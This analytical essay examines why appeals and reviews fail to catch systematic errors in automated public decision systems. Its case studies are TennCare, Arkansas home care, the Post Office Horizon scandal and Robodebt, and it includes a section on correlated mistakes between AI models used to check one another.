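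TennCare could not tell whom else it had misplaced, and relied on those people to appeal or reapply. Appeals are a particularly poor way to find this flaw, because the flaw also misdirects the letters telling people about decisions they could appeal. The problem also occurred outside Tennessee. In *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors*, Pradhan and Liss (2024) used state audits, court documents and interviews to report that these systems had sent Medicaid paperwork to wrong addresses and that problems could take months to fix.

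People can also know the outcome of a decision but be unable to judge whether it is a mistake. In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles and offered those in the third no attractive help. Gontarz (2023), in *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making*, reports that the authorities kept both the questionnaire and the algorithm secret so that people could not learn which answers to give. Someone in the third profile therefore had little means of checking the result. Panoptykon, a non-governmental organisation, eventually obtained the questions through its right to public information and published them.

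Carlissa Caudill, a TennCare member with severe lung disease, had a good case in Shavell's terms and pursued it, but she knew only that TennCare had made a mistake, not what it was. She received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit that makes people in Tennessee automatically eligible for TennCare, but TEDS failed to recognise this. TennCare's questionnaire had no question about SSI, so she wrote about her illness in the margin. TennCare then asked her to identify its mistake, closed her first appeal for lack of information and refused two new applications. It restored her coverage in November 2019, after lawyers at the Tennessee Justice Center wrote to say that she received SSI.

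Pursuing a case also takes time and money. Landau and colleagues point out that many people cannot afford a lawyer, that free legal services have very limited capacity, and that a challenge can take people away from work or from caring for relatives. In Michigan, Marie Noon spent months getting the state to reverse a mistaken refusal of Medicaid in 2025. Noon, a former bank manager who describes herself as "tech-savvy", said she had wanted to give up several times (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026, *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*). People with less experience of paperwork presumably give up more often.

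The Tennessee judge wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to receive benefits the law gives them. As long as people do need these, reviewers will mostly see the cases of those who have at least one of them, but there is no reason to expect a software flaw to affect only those people.

### Appeals that never reach a hearing

Some people appeal but never get a hearing. Federal Medicaid rules let a state refuse a hearing when the only issue is a law that automatically changes benefits for some or all recipients. The rules thus separate people who object to a rule from people who dispute how it applies to their own facts. This is reasonable when the rule is a statute, which a hearing officer cannot rewrite. It works less well for software, because a systematic flaw is often a wrong rule inside the program, and a complaint about that rule can easily sound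 like a complaint about the law.

TennCare relied on this exception for its "valid factual dispute" policy. Its lawyers sent an appeal to a hearing only if they could identify a dispute that, if resolved in the person's favour, would entitle them to relief. TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, argued that the policy removed only appeals against the law itself. The District Court held that he was wrong on the facts and the law, and gave Samantha Turner's appeal as an example.

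TennCare had approved Turner, her husband and one of their children but refused the other two. When an agent asked for her reasons, she replied that she did not know what to say, but that if the rest of the family qualified, the other two children should as well. This came close to describing the fault, which was that TEDS failed to give children a category called Transitional Medicaid automatically when it gave that category to their parents. TennCare wrote to ask what mistake she thought it had made, received no answer by the deadline and closed both children's appeals. Her husband told TennCare that the letters had arrived after the deadline.

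Skai Anders, a child with spina bifida, also lost coverage because a computer error kept her from getting Transitional Medicaid. TennCare approved her again after establishing that her father had left the household, so it no longer needed proof of his income. If staff had recorded his departure as the ground for reversal, it would not have matched anything in the Turner file, even though the same software failure had apparently affected both families. The Bayesian calculation assumes that the recorded ground reflects the real cause, which would have been false in this case.

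Screening appeals does not have to have this effect. Shavell (2010) proposed letting appellants choose discretionary review, in which the court first decides whether to hear the appeal, while keeping their right to a direct appeal. Appellants could then save money without giving up their right to a hearing. TennCare's policy did not offer this choice.

Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about terminations and renewals of coverage. It resolved 74,629 (84%) in the appellant's favour without a hearing and held hearings in 6,706. Appellants withdrew 1,502, and the remaining 5,767 ended with neither a hearing nor a favourable result.

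Individual cases did lead to some wider repairs. The experiences of Caudill, another SSI recipient called Johnny Walker, and others prompted TennCare in 2020 to start asking the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's SSI had stopped before denying coverage on that basis. This safeguard could protect people who had never appealed. However, it came more than a year after the software's launch, and the Tennessee Justice Center had identified the problem for TennCare in both Caudill's and Walker's cases. TennCare did not add questions about past SSI to its questionnaires until September 2023.

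### What the number of reversals leaves open

The 84% figure does not establish that most of TennCare's terminations were wrong, because some people may have won by sending in missing documents, and those who appealed may have differed from those who did not. Even perfect reviews of every appeal would leave the overall error rate very uncertain.

Suppose an office refuses 10,000 people, 300 of them appeal and the tribunal reverses 180 refusals. Assume also that the tribunal is always right. Then at least 180 refusals were wrong and at least 120 were correct, but nobody has checked the other 9,700. If those were all correct, the error rate is 180 in 10,000, or 1.8%. If they were all wrong, it is 9,880 in 10,000, or 98.8%. The overturn rate is 60% either way. In general, for N decisions, A appeals and R reversals:

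R ÷ N ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − (A − R) ÷ N

A narrower estimate requires an assumption about who appeals. If everyone with a wrong refusal appeals, as in Shavell's ideal case, the error rate is 1.8%. If only a tenth of these people appeal, it is 18%. If people with wrong and correct refusals appeal equally often, it is 60%, the same as the overturn rate.

A weaker assumption is that people who were wrongly refused are at least as likely to appeal as people who were correctly refused. The share of errors among appeals would then be at least as high as among all refusals, so the overall error rate could not exceed 60%. But even this assumption can fail for some flaws. For example, people whose records TennCare changed to the wrong address were probably less likely to appeal than people who received their letters and knew that they no longer qualified.

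The office also cannot tell from the number of reversals what caused the errors it has not seen. If a flaw wrongly refused 2,000 of the 10,000 people and none of them appealed, the office would still record 300 appeals and 180 reversals.

Peter Blanck, the plaintiffs' expert witness in Tennessee, faced a similar difficulty after concluding that TennCare's arrangements for helping disabled people were inadequate. The state's lawyer objected that he had looked at four cases the plaintiffs had picked because something had gone wrong in them. Blanck said this was a problem only if those cases were unrepresentative, but he had not drawn a random sample that could have shown whether they were. The District Court excluded his testimony as unreliable, partly because of how he had selected his evidence. It could still rule against the software, because officials had testified about particular defects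 and the two sides had agreed on what went wrong in many of the plaintiffs' files. Evidence of how a program works can establish that a flaw is systematic without an estimate of how many decisions it affected.

### How litigation exposed the flaws in Arkansas

In Arkansas, people who challenged cuts to their home care used evidence of this kind to stop an entire system. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead of nurses' assessments to determine how much care disabled residents needed. The system recorded an amputee as having no foot problems and reduced his care. Calo and Citron write that the change harmed nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients and left some severely disabled people alone for hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine. They call relief from the software's decisions "all but impossible" to obtain.

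In federal court, agency officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. The agency had access to every recipient's file, yet under cross-examination it and its partners conceded that they had failed to detect errors the litigants had found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to detect them. The court barred the agency from using the system. The case is good evidence that individuals can expose a systematic error, even one the system's makers have missed.

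Several conditions probably helped. Many of the residents already had home care, so unlike first-time applicants, they could compare their new hours with their old ones. The algorithm affected so many people that lawyers could compare their cases, and Calo and Citron cite a document by Kevin De Liban on the system's absurdities. The litigants could also question under oath the people who had designed and sold the system, which is rarely possible in ordinary benefit appeals.

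The litigation also went beyond case-by-case review, because the court considered whether the agency could keep using the system. English courts can do something similar through what scholars call systemic review, in which a judge examines the rules of a decision-making system and not just one official's conduct. Gontarz reports that scholars see this as promising for automated decisions, because judging single cases keeps courts from looking closely at the design choices that caused the error. But he concludes that Polish administrative courts do not have the legal power to evaluate policymaking in this way. Whether people harmed by the same flaw can challenge the whole system or only their own decisions may therefore depend on the country.

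The Arkansas case gives little idea of how often such challenges succeed, because there is no judgment to study for flaws that nobody litigated. Even after the Arkansas litigants showed that the algorithm was defective, officials in New York were still using it when Calo and Citron wrote in 2020.

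## When the reviewer relies on the same source as the decision

The Arkansas residents had evidence that did not come from the algorithm. One of them knew he was an amputee, regardless of what the system had recorded about his feet. Many reviewers have no such evidence because they check a decision against the same data that produced it.

Suppose a second official checks all 10,000 of the invented benefit office's refusals. Clerks' typing errors caused 200 of them, and the software caused another 2,000 by treating a tax refund as monthly income. The official compares each file with the original application form and catches 80% of the typing errors. But the official checks other income on the same screen that the software used. That screen shows the refund as a monthly payment, so the official notices only 5% of the refund errors. In total, the official finds 160 typing errors and 100 refund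 errors, and misses the other 1,940, or 88% of all the mistakes.

A third official who works the same way would leave 8 typing errors and 1,805 refund errors. If each official caught 80% of every kind of error, the two checks would have left only 88 of the 2,200 mistakes. A manager who planted typing errors in the files and found that the two officials together caught 96% of them might well believe that only 88 mistakes were left.

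*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, proposes measuring this problem by dividing the share of real errors that a checker misses by the share of independently planted errors it misses. A result of 1 means that the checker's failures are independent of the original ones, and a higher result means that the two tend to occur together. For the second official, the ratio is 88% ÷ 20%, or 4.4. Calculating it requires cases in which someone already knows the right answer, and therefore at least one source of facts that the checker did not use.

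### How Horizon produced shortfalls

Horizon is the accounting software that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied it. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, explains in the CCRC's *Post Office Horizon cases* that Horizon recorded transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. Subpostmasters, who run independent branches on the Post Office's behalf, counted their cash every day and entered the total. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall:

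shortfall = cash that Horizon expects − cash that someone counts

A fault that adds £4,000 to Horizon's figure for the cash a branch should hold creates a £4,000 shortfall without any money going missing. An auditor who recounts the cash checks only what the branch actually holds. If Horizon's figure is £30,000 and the branch holds £26,000, ten careful auditors will all report that £4,000 is missing. Their agreement confirms that the subpostmaster counted correctly, but it is no evidence that the £4,000 ever existed.

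The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses or gains. It found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew this or should have known it. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

The Post Office treated a shortfall as a debt the subpostmaster owed under contract. According to Computer Weekly, subpostmasters were responsible for the loss unless they could prove otherwise. Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters and branch staff in England and Wales. It used Horizon's data as evidence that money was missing, then argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. Other authorities brought similar prosecutions in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The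 inquiry concluded that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands liable for losses. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for redress.

Many subpostmasters have said that when they asked for help, the Post Office told them that nobody else was having problems with Horizon. But subpostmasters had begun to complain almost as soon as the software arrived. A subpostmaster who believes that thousands of other branches balance every week has good reason to suspect a bookkeeping mistake or a dishonest assistant, and may pay the shortfall without disputing it. In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office described a mindset within the organisation that blamed any problem with Horizon on user error or dishonesty. Anyone who assumed this would not treat a complaint as evidence of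 a fault in the software.

The litigation that ended this pattern examined the software itself. About 555 claimants sued the Post Office together, and in 2019 the High Court accepted their main arguments, including those about Horizon's reliability. In 2024 Parliament passed an act quashing convictions that met its conditions.

### Investigators who kept to their own cases

Jon Longman spent more than a decade investigating subpostmasters for the Post Office. In evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), he said that his five-week training course had not focused on Horizon at all and that investigators were "always told Horizon was robust and fit for purpose". He had not thought a challenge to Horizon in one case was relevant to another unless someone had found a bug. This reasoning is close to circular, because comparing challenges from different branches is one of the main ways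 to find a bug.

Longman had several chances to make such comparisons during the prosecution of Seema Misra, who ran the branch at West Byfleet in Surrey. In January 2010 his barrister asked about an error at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. A Fujitsu specialist who had given evidence in another subpostmaster's case in 2006 had apparently been cross-examined about the error. Longman asked Fujitsu about it, and Gareth Jenkins, who worked there, answered in a statement. Longman thought the bug was isolated and had no bearing on West Byfleet. He had looked beyond Horizon's figures, but only by asking the company that supplied Horizon.

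Longman's colleague Lisa Allen had a case at the same time that also looked likely to need an expert on Horizon, and Longman had sat in on an early interview in it. He told the inquiry that they would not have discussed their cases much, because investigators tended to focus on their own. He had also written in his witness statement that no subpostmaster had blamed Horizon during the early stages of one of his investigations. He corrected this after seeing documents from a case he had led, in which a Mrs O'Dell had done so.

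Longman did learn of other investigators' cases when he began compiling a list of challenges for the Post Office's civil lawyers. Counsel to the inquiry dated this to 2011 at the earliest, when Horizon had been in use for more than a decade.

The investigators are only partly an example of honest reviewers misled by a shared source. People at Fujitsu and the Post Office had information that would have helped the defence, and Longman accepted that staff had not acted on some of the disclosure requests in Misra's case. But concealment was easier because people outside those organisations had no figures of their own to contradict Horizon's. The inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew what. *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the remaining five volumes were some months from completion.

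### The presumption that computers work

Under a 1984 act, a party relying on computer evidence in an English criminal court had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had worked properly at all relevant times and that any faults had not affected its output. Baroness Chakrabarti described this test to the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament repealed the test in 1999, the year the Horizon rollout began, on the advice of the Law Commission. The Post Office had supported the change, complaining that the test could hamper prosecutions.

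Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the classic wording, which concerns mechanical instruments. People can often see that a machine has broken, but faulty software can produce a neat and plausible account for one branch while working well at another.

A defendant can rebut the presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute, once someone shows that the software may not have worked correctly, the party relying on it must prove that it did. But the evidence of a fault was largely in records that Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled, so the presumption put the burden of finding the fault on the subpostmaster, who was less able to look for it than they were.

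The old test might not have prevented the convictions. A prosecutor could have called a Fujitsu witness to say that Horizon was working, and a court with no other source might have accepted this. But the prosecution would at least have had to raise the question in every case, even when the defendant never thought to blame the computer. Green thinks the law and the courts' procedures failed, and argues that this makes the decision-makers more culpable, because they knew or should have known how harshly the rules would treat defendants.

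Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In its press release, the ministry warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could delay cases, since digital evidence is now common in fraud and sexual offence trials. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely records. This distinction may be hard to draw in a system like Horizon, where the list of transactions looks like a record but the expected cash balance is calculated from that list.

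In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore the 1984 test, then withdrew it. In March she proposed replacing the presumption with court rules for challenging computer evidence. Peers in the March debate expected the government to amend the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, according to Parallel Parliament, and one complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system.

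The courts also depend on their own software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations in August 2025 that people in the courts service had covered up a bug that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden from view.

### What the prosecution figures could have shown

Even if nobody could see the fault by examining a single case, the number of prosecutions might have revealed it. The best available series on the Post Office's own prosecutions in England and Wales is in the *Fifth Witness Statement of Simon Recaldin* (2024), which Recaldin gave to the inquiry on the Post Office's behalf. The middle column counts cases that relied on Horizon data, or would have if the branch had used Horizon. The last column counts those that involved a shortfall or other accounting discrepancy.

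| Year the investigation began | Comparable prosecutions | Shortfall-related |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–95 (total) | 29 | 9 |
| 1996 | 26 | 15 |
| 1997 | 39 | 18 |
| 1998 | 70 | 29 |
| 1999 | 101 | 22 |
| 2000 | 98 | 30 |
| 2001 | 63 | 28 |
| 2002 | 75 | 31 |
| 2003 | 58 | 34 |
| 2004 | 94 | 34 |
| 2005 | 64 | 44 |
| 2006 | 48 | 43 |
| 2007 | 51 | 35 |
| 2008 | 77 | 70 |
| 2009 | 63 | 59 |
| 2010 | 41 | 36 |
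| 2011 | 41 | 32 |
| 2012 | 44 | 38 |
| 2013–15 (total) | 5 | 5 |

The middle column would not have alarmed anyone when Horizon arrived. Prosecutions peaked at 101 in 1999, and none of those cases came from a branch that was already using Horizon. By 2001 the number had fallen to 63, and all of the cases came from branches using Horizon.

Other ways of counting give a very different impression. The Post Office's *POL FOIA response to Mr Nick Wallis* (2020) counted convictions by year, and found 20 in 1998, 50 in 1999 and 78 in 2001. These figures don't show that the rollout caused a surge, because courts were still convicting people whose investigations had begun before their branches had Horizon. The Post Office's *Freedom of Information Request* (2024) compared 333 prosecutions before Horizon with 633 that used Horizon data up to 2009, a rise of 90%, and warned that the increase did not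 necessarily reflect the rollout. The warning was justified because few records survive from the early 1990s. Counting only from 1996, prosecutions averaged 59 a year before Horizon and 63 a year with it.

The shortfall cases are more informative. They averaged 28 a year from 1998 to 2002. If such cases arose independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of the yearly number would be about the square root of 28, or 5.3. The 34 cases in 2003 and again in 2004 were therefore within the normal range, but the 44 in 2005 were three standard deviations above the average, and the 70 in 2008 were eight above it. An official watching this column alone would have had a reason to ask questions at the end of 2005 and a very strong one three years later. Investigations that the Post Office had begun by the end of 2005 led to 181 shortfall prosecutions in branches with Horizon, and another 318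 followed.

The official would not have known what the increase meant. The number of prosecutions depends on how many investigators an organisation employs and which offences it pursues, so it can jump for reasons unrelated to software. The official also could not have used the series to tell false shortfalls from better detection of real theft, and a manager who trusted Horizon would probably have taken the rise as proof that it was catching thieves. Even the shortfall share is misleading, because it rose from 36% of comparable cases in 2004 to 90% in 2006 mainly as the other cases fell from 60 to 5. Recaldin reports a clear correlation between the use of Horizon and the growth in shortfall cases, but does not think the data can explain why the numbers changed.

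The years before Horizon may not be a clean comparison either. From 1992, about a tenth of branches used an earlier accounting program called Capture. The first appeal against a conviction linked to Capture was going to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing it.

No one at the time seems to have had this table. Post Office staff had kept the information in more than 100 spreadsheets, which the law firm Peters & Peters finished combining in May 2024.

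### AI models that check other models

An organisation that uses a language model to make decisions can have a second model check them, and may choose one from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 of them in pairs on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. In a second comparison of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

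Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Among the 71 models, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with only 2.2 points for having the same developer. A stronger checker may therefore make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them with the model it checks.

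Random choice is a low baseline, however. Exam writers choose tempting wrong options, so even two students who had never met would pick the same one more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the effect of accuracy. If the key is wrong, two good models that both choose the right answer count as agreeing on an error.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge the others' answers, and each judge overrated models less accurate than itself. For example, suppose a judge accepts only the answers it would have given itself. It answers 80% of questions correctly, a weaker model answers 60% correctly, and both are wrong on 15%. The judge wrongly rejects the weaker model's correct answers on the 5% of questions where only the judge is wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, the judge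 also wrongly accepts answers on 5% of all questions. Its estimate of the weaker model's accuracy is then 60%, which is correct only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge wrongly accepts answers on 9% of all questions and estimates the model's accuracy at 64%.

Using many models does not remove the problem. In a simulation with real CVs, 20 employers each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none.

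Work from 2026 provides similar evidence for software. Ghanem reports that two teams had AI coding agents write separate programs for the same task and found that the programs often failed together. Ghanem's larger claim, that models from one family will share blind spots when they write, defend and attack the same code, remains a hypothesis. Ghanem also finds that other kinds of tools can restore independence. A mathematical proof that a program never divides by zero does not depend on any language model's judgment, although it gives no protection if the specification is wrong.

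### Why human reviewers are not automatically independent

A natural objection is that people share assumptions too. The experiment that the 2026 teams repeated was originally about people. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow. Ghanem explains such results with a formula that builds on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee:

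chance that an error occurs and escapes = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the reviewer is most likely to miss errors in the cases where the decision-maker is most likely to make them. Suppose half of an office's cases are easy and half are hard. Officials err in 2% of easy cases and reviewers miss 10% of those errors, while in hard cases officials err 18% of the time and reviewers miss 70% of the errors. Overall, 6.4% of cases end with an uncorrected error, compared with the 4% we would get by multiplying the average error rate (10%) by the average miss rate (40%). The difference arises because officials and reviewers both do worse on hard cases, even if neither copies the other.

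Horizon supports the objection, since the auditors, investigators and judges who relied on its figures were all human. Replacing an AI reviewer with a person who reads the same file therefore does not guarantee independence. It helps even less if the person sees the system's answer first, because that answer can shape the person's view, as Ghanem points out. An AI reviewer with access to the applicant's bank statements could be a more independent check than an official without them.

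Such outside evidence exists when an event left a record that did not come from the decision-making system. A bank statement shows that a tax refund arrived only once. Payslips could show what people targeted by Robodebt had earned, if they still had them. For some Horizon transactions, such as benefit payments, another organisation would have had its own record of what the branch had paid out. But a cash purchase of stamps probably left no record outside the branch.

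Records held by different offices can come from the same source. If the tax authority sends its earnings figures to a benefit office, any mistake the tax authority made will appear in both databases, and they will agree when compared. To establish that two records are independent, an investigator has to trace each figure back to whoever first observed the event.

Some decisions have no outside record to consult. A disability assessment depends on a judgement about what someone can do, so the nearest equivalent is a new examination by someone who has not read the first report. A prediction that a borrower will default cannot be checked when the lender makes it, and if the lender refuses the loan, no one will learn whether the borrower would have repaid it. When the dispute is about what a rule means, the statute is public, so a reviewer can work through it without using the program.

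Obtaining outside evidence takes time, so an office may ask for it only in some reviews. If the invented office asked for bank statements in one in ten of the 400 reconsiderations requested by people with tax refunds, about 40 files would contain clear proof of what the software had done.

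## When a corrected case changes nothing for the others

Forty files with clear proof would help the other applicants only if someone used them to change the software. Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members in Australia issued 431 decisions questioning the method behind Robodebt, a scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. While the scheme lasted, the government corrected the debts in individual cases but kept using the same method on everyone else.

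### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so working claimants report their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the benefits service. Employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records for years. Each year, staff used to pick out the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and ask claimants and employers for details before deciding whether anyone owed money.

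Robodebt removed most of that work. According to an overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department asked claimants to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or could not show what they had earned in each fortnight, the software divided the employer's total equally among the fortnights it covered and treated the result as their real earnings, a method called income averaging. Some people confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, and nobody warned them that the software would then average it.

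Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, when her job ends, and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight from January to June. Under simplified rules, she can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. She earns nothing while she is claiming, reports this truthfully and correctly receives the full $550. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights:

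averaged earnings = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000

benefit due on averaged earnings = $550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $100

| Fortnight | Actual earnings | Benefit paid | Averaged earnings | Benefit due on the average | False debt so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 (each) | $2,000 | none claimed | $1,000 | – | $0 |
| 14 | $0 | $550 | $1,000 | $100 | $450 |
| 15 | $0 | $550 | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
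| 16 | $0 | $550 | $1,000 | $100 | $1,350 |
| 17 to 25 (each) | $0 | $550 | $1,000 | $100 | rises by $450 a fortnight |
| 26 | $0 | $550 | $1,000 | $100 | $5,850 |

The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring her bill to $6,435. She owes nothing, but to prove it she would need records of when she earned the money. The department was asking about periods up to five years earlier, though its website had told claimants to keep their payslips for six months.

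Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight, which may be why it seemed plausible. It goes wrong for people whose earnings vary, so the error is systematic. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, singled out students, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. The department compared averaging with manual calculation in 2014, before the scheme began. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The summary does not give the size of the differences, but such a high share should have been enough to stop the project for further checks.

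In September 2016 the department began sending out 20,000 notices a week, as many as its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives the final total as 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. In 2020 the government promised refunds, which came to $746 million for about 381,000 people. Carney puts the total the government had to repay or write off at $1.751 billion. A further settlement in 2025, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026, raised the cost to $2.4 billion.

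### Rulings that nobody else could read

Very few of these debts reached an independent reviewer. People had to go through two internal reviews before they could apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and the department sometimes avoided or delayed the formal decision they needed in order to apply. Carney calculates that about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. By comparison, British claimants appealed against 7% of Personal Independence Payment decisions.

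Terry Carney, a law professor, was then a member of the tribunal. Before ruling on one debt in March 2017, he put several questions of law to the department and invited it to the hearing. Kyrou (2024) reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the department sent nobody and that its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and that the method was therefore unlawful. He ruled against the scheme four more times that year.

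In cases like this, the department followed the tribunal's decision on the individual debt and otherwise ignored the ruling. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other claimants, their lawyers and journalists could not learn of them. If the department had appealed, the case would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions, but the department's lawyers found no error of law to appeal against. The department also did not tell the members who heard later cases about Carney's ruling. Justice Emilios Kyrou considers that this breached its obligations as a model litigant, the standard of fair conduct the Australian government is supposed to meet in legal disputes.

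If the lawyers could find no legal error in a ruling that averaging did not prove a debt, the department had no good reason to go on averaging. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed its appeals branch, accepted at the Royal Commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct. The department relied instead on the fact that some tribunal members had accepted averaging.

Those members were in the minority. Kyrou counts 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it, so the department lost roughly four cases in five. Some of the 114 may have been right, since averaging works for people with steady pay. But The Canberra Times reports that, according to the Royal Commission, those decisions did not consider the statutory provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

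Carney gives a lower figure of around 210 first-tier rulings against Robodebt, probably because the two counts include different cases. The 431 decisions run to 2022, more than two years after the government stopped raising debts by averaging alone, and they include cases in which the tribunal doubted the calculation without calling the method unlawful. Whichever count is right, the department did not appeal any of the adverse first-tier rulings.

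Even finding the cases afterwards was hard, because the department had never labelled them. Staff had to search debt files by hand for runs of identical fortnightly earnings, which people with casual work rarely have. They could not do the same for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people objected and gave up before reaching the tribunal.

By May 2018, at least one person in the department had given a written reason for keeping the rulings quiet. They recommended against appealing one case, warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme.

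### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was better placed than the tribunal to find a systematic error, because he could investigate a whole programme without waiting for an appeal. He opened an investigation in early 2017, when the press was reporting many wrong debts, and its scope included whether the scheme was lawful.

A second department, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare law and policy. Its lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. When the Ombudsman asked for legal advice on averaging, Social Services sent only a new in-house opinion, which defended it as a last resort without citing any statute or case. After a second request, officials also sent the 2014 advice and said Human Services had since changed its plans to let people correct the tax data. This was untrue, because the original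 plan had also let people correct the data.

The Ombudsman's office sent out a draft of its report on 10 March 2017, two days after Carney's first ruling. In the final version, published in April, the Ombudsman criticised many technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Human Services staff had contributed a good deal to the text. Ministers and officials then cited the report to journalists, opposition politicians and a Senate committee as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

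The false explanation only partly accounts for this failure. Carney points to the Royal Commission's finding that the Ombudsman's office already had strong powers it did not use, and that it left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. In 2018 the office raised the question of legality again, and Human Services persuaded it not to mention the issue in its next report. The Ombudsman examined the system as a whole, but much like the auditors who checked Post Office branches against Horizon's figures, his office relied heavily on information from the organisation it was checking.

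### How the scheme ended

One tribunal ruling against averaging did have a wider effect inside government. In mid-2018 Human Services referred it to Social Services, where officials had also noticed a critical article by Carney. They asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm sent a draft advising that the law did not permit officials to work out a person's benefit by averaging. Social Services never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

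Claimants finally stopped the scheme by going to the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised Human Services in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the claimant's debt. The department used other evidence to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend averaging and obtain a ruling. According to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022), Craig Storen, a former general manager, told the Royal Commission that the department still considered averaging valid at the time. If so, it is hard to see why it avoided a ruling. Correcting one claimant's debt had become a way to protect averaging from a court decision.

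In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's pay had been steady over exactly the period the employer reported. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became final, a minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts from averaged data alone.

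*Amato* was also one person's case, but it helped others because the court could make a public declaration about the method. A tribunal member's decision was private, and the department could treat it as applying to a single debt.

### What officials knew

The delay may have happened because nobody put the rulings together. Bundy told the Royal Commission that she had never read Carney's first ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*. She said the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and a branch of 400 people could not read them all. That is only about 33 decisions a year per person, so the number alone is a poor excuse, although the staff had other work to do. But the department had no reliable way to pick out the rulings that mattered, and its chief counsel, Annette Musolino, accepted that she had failed to set one up. The Secretary of Social Services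 had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the Secretary about the adverse ones.

There is stronger evidence that some officials knew enough and did not act. Bundy sent Musolino a list of summaries of tribunal cases about the scheme on 19 April 2017, and an updated version on 18 May. The update included Carney's March ruling, the most important of the cases, and noted that there were no grounds for appeal. Someone had therefore put the cases together about ten weeks after that ruling, but the government continued to raise debts by averaging for another 30 months. A better system for finding patterns might have produced the list sooner, but it would not have shortened those 30 months unless someone had acted on the list.

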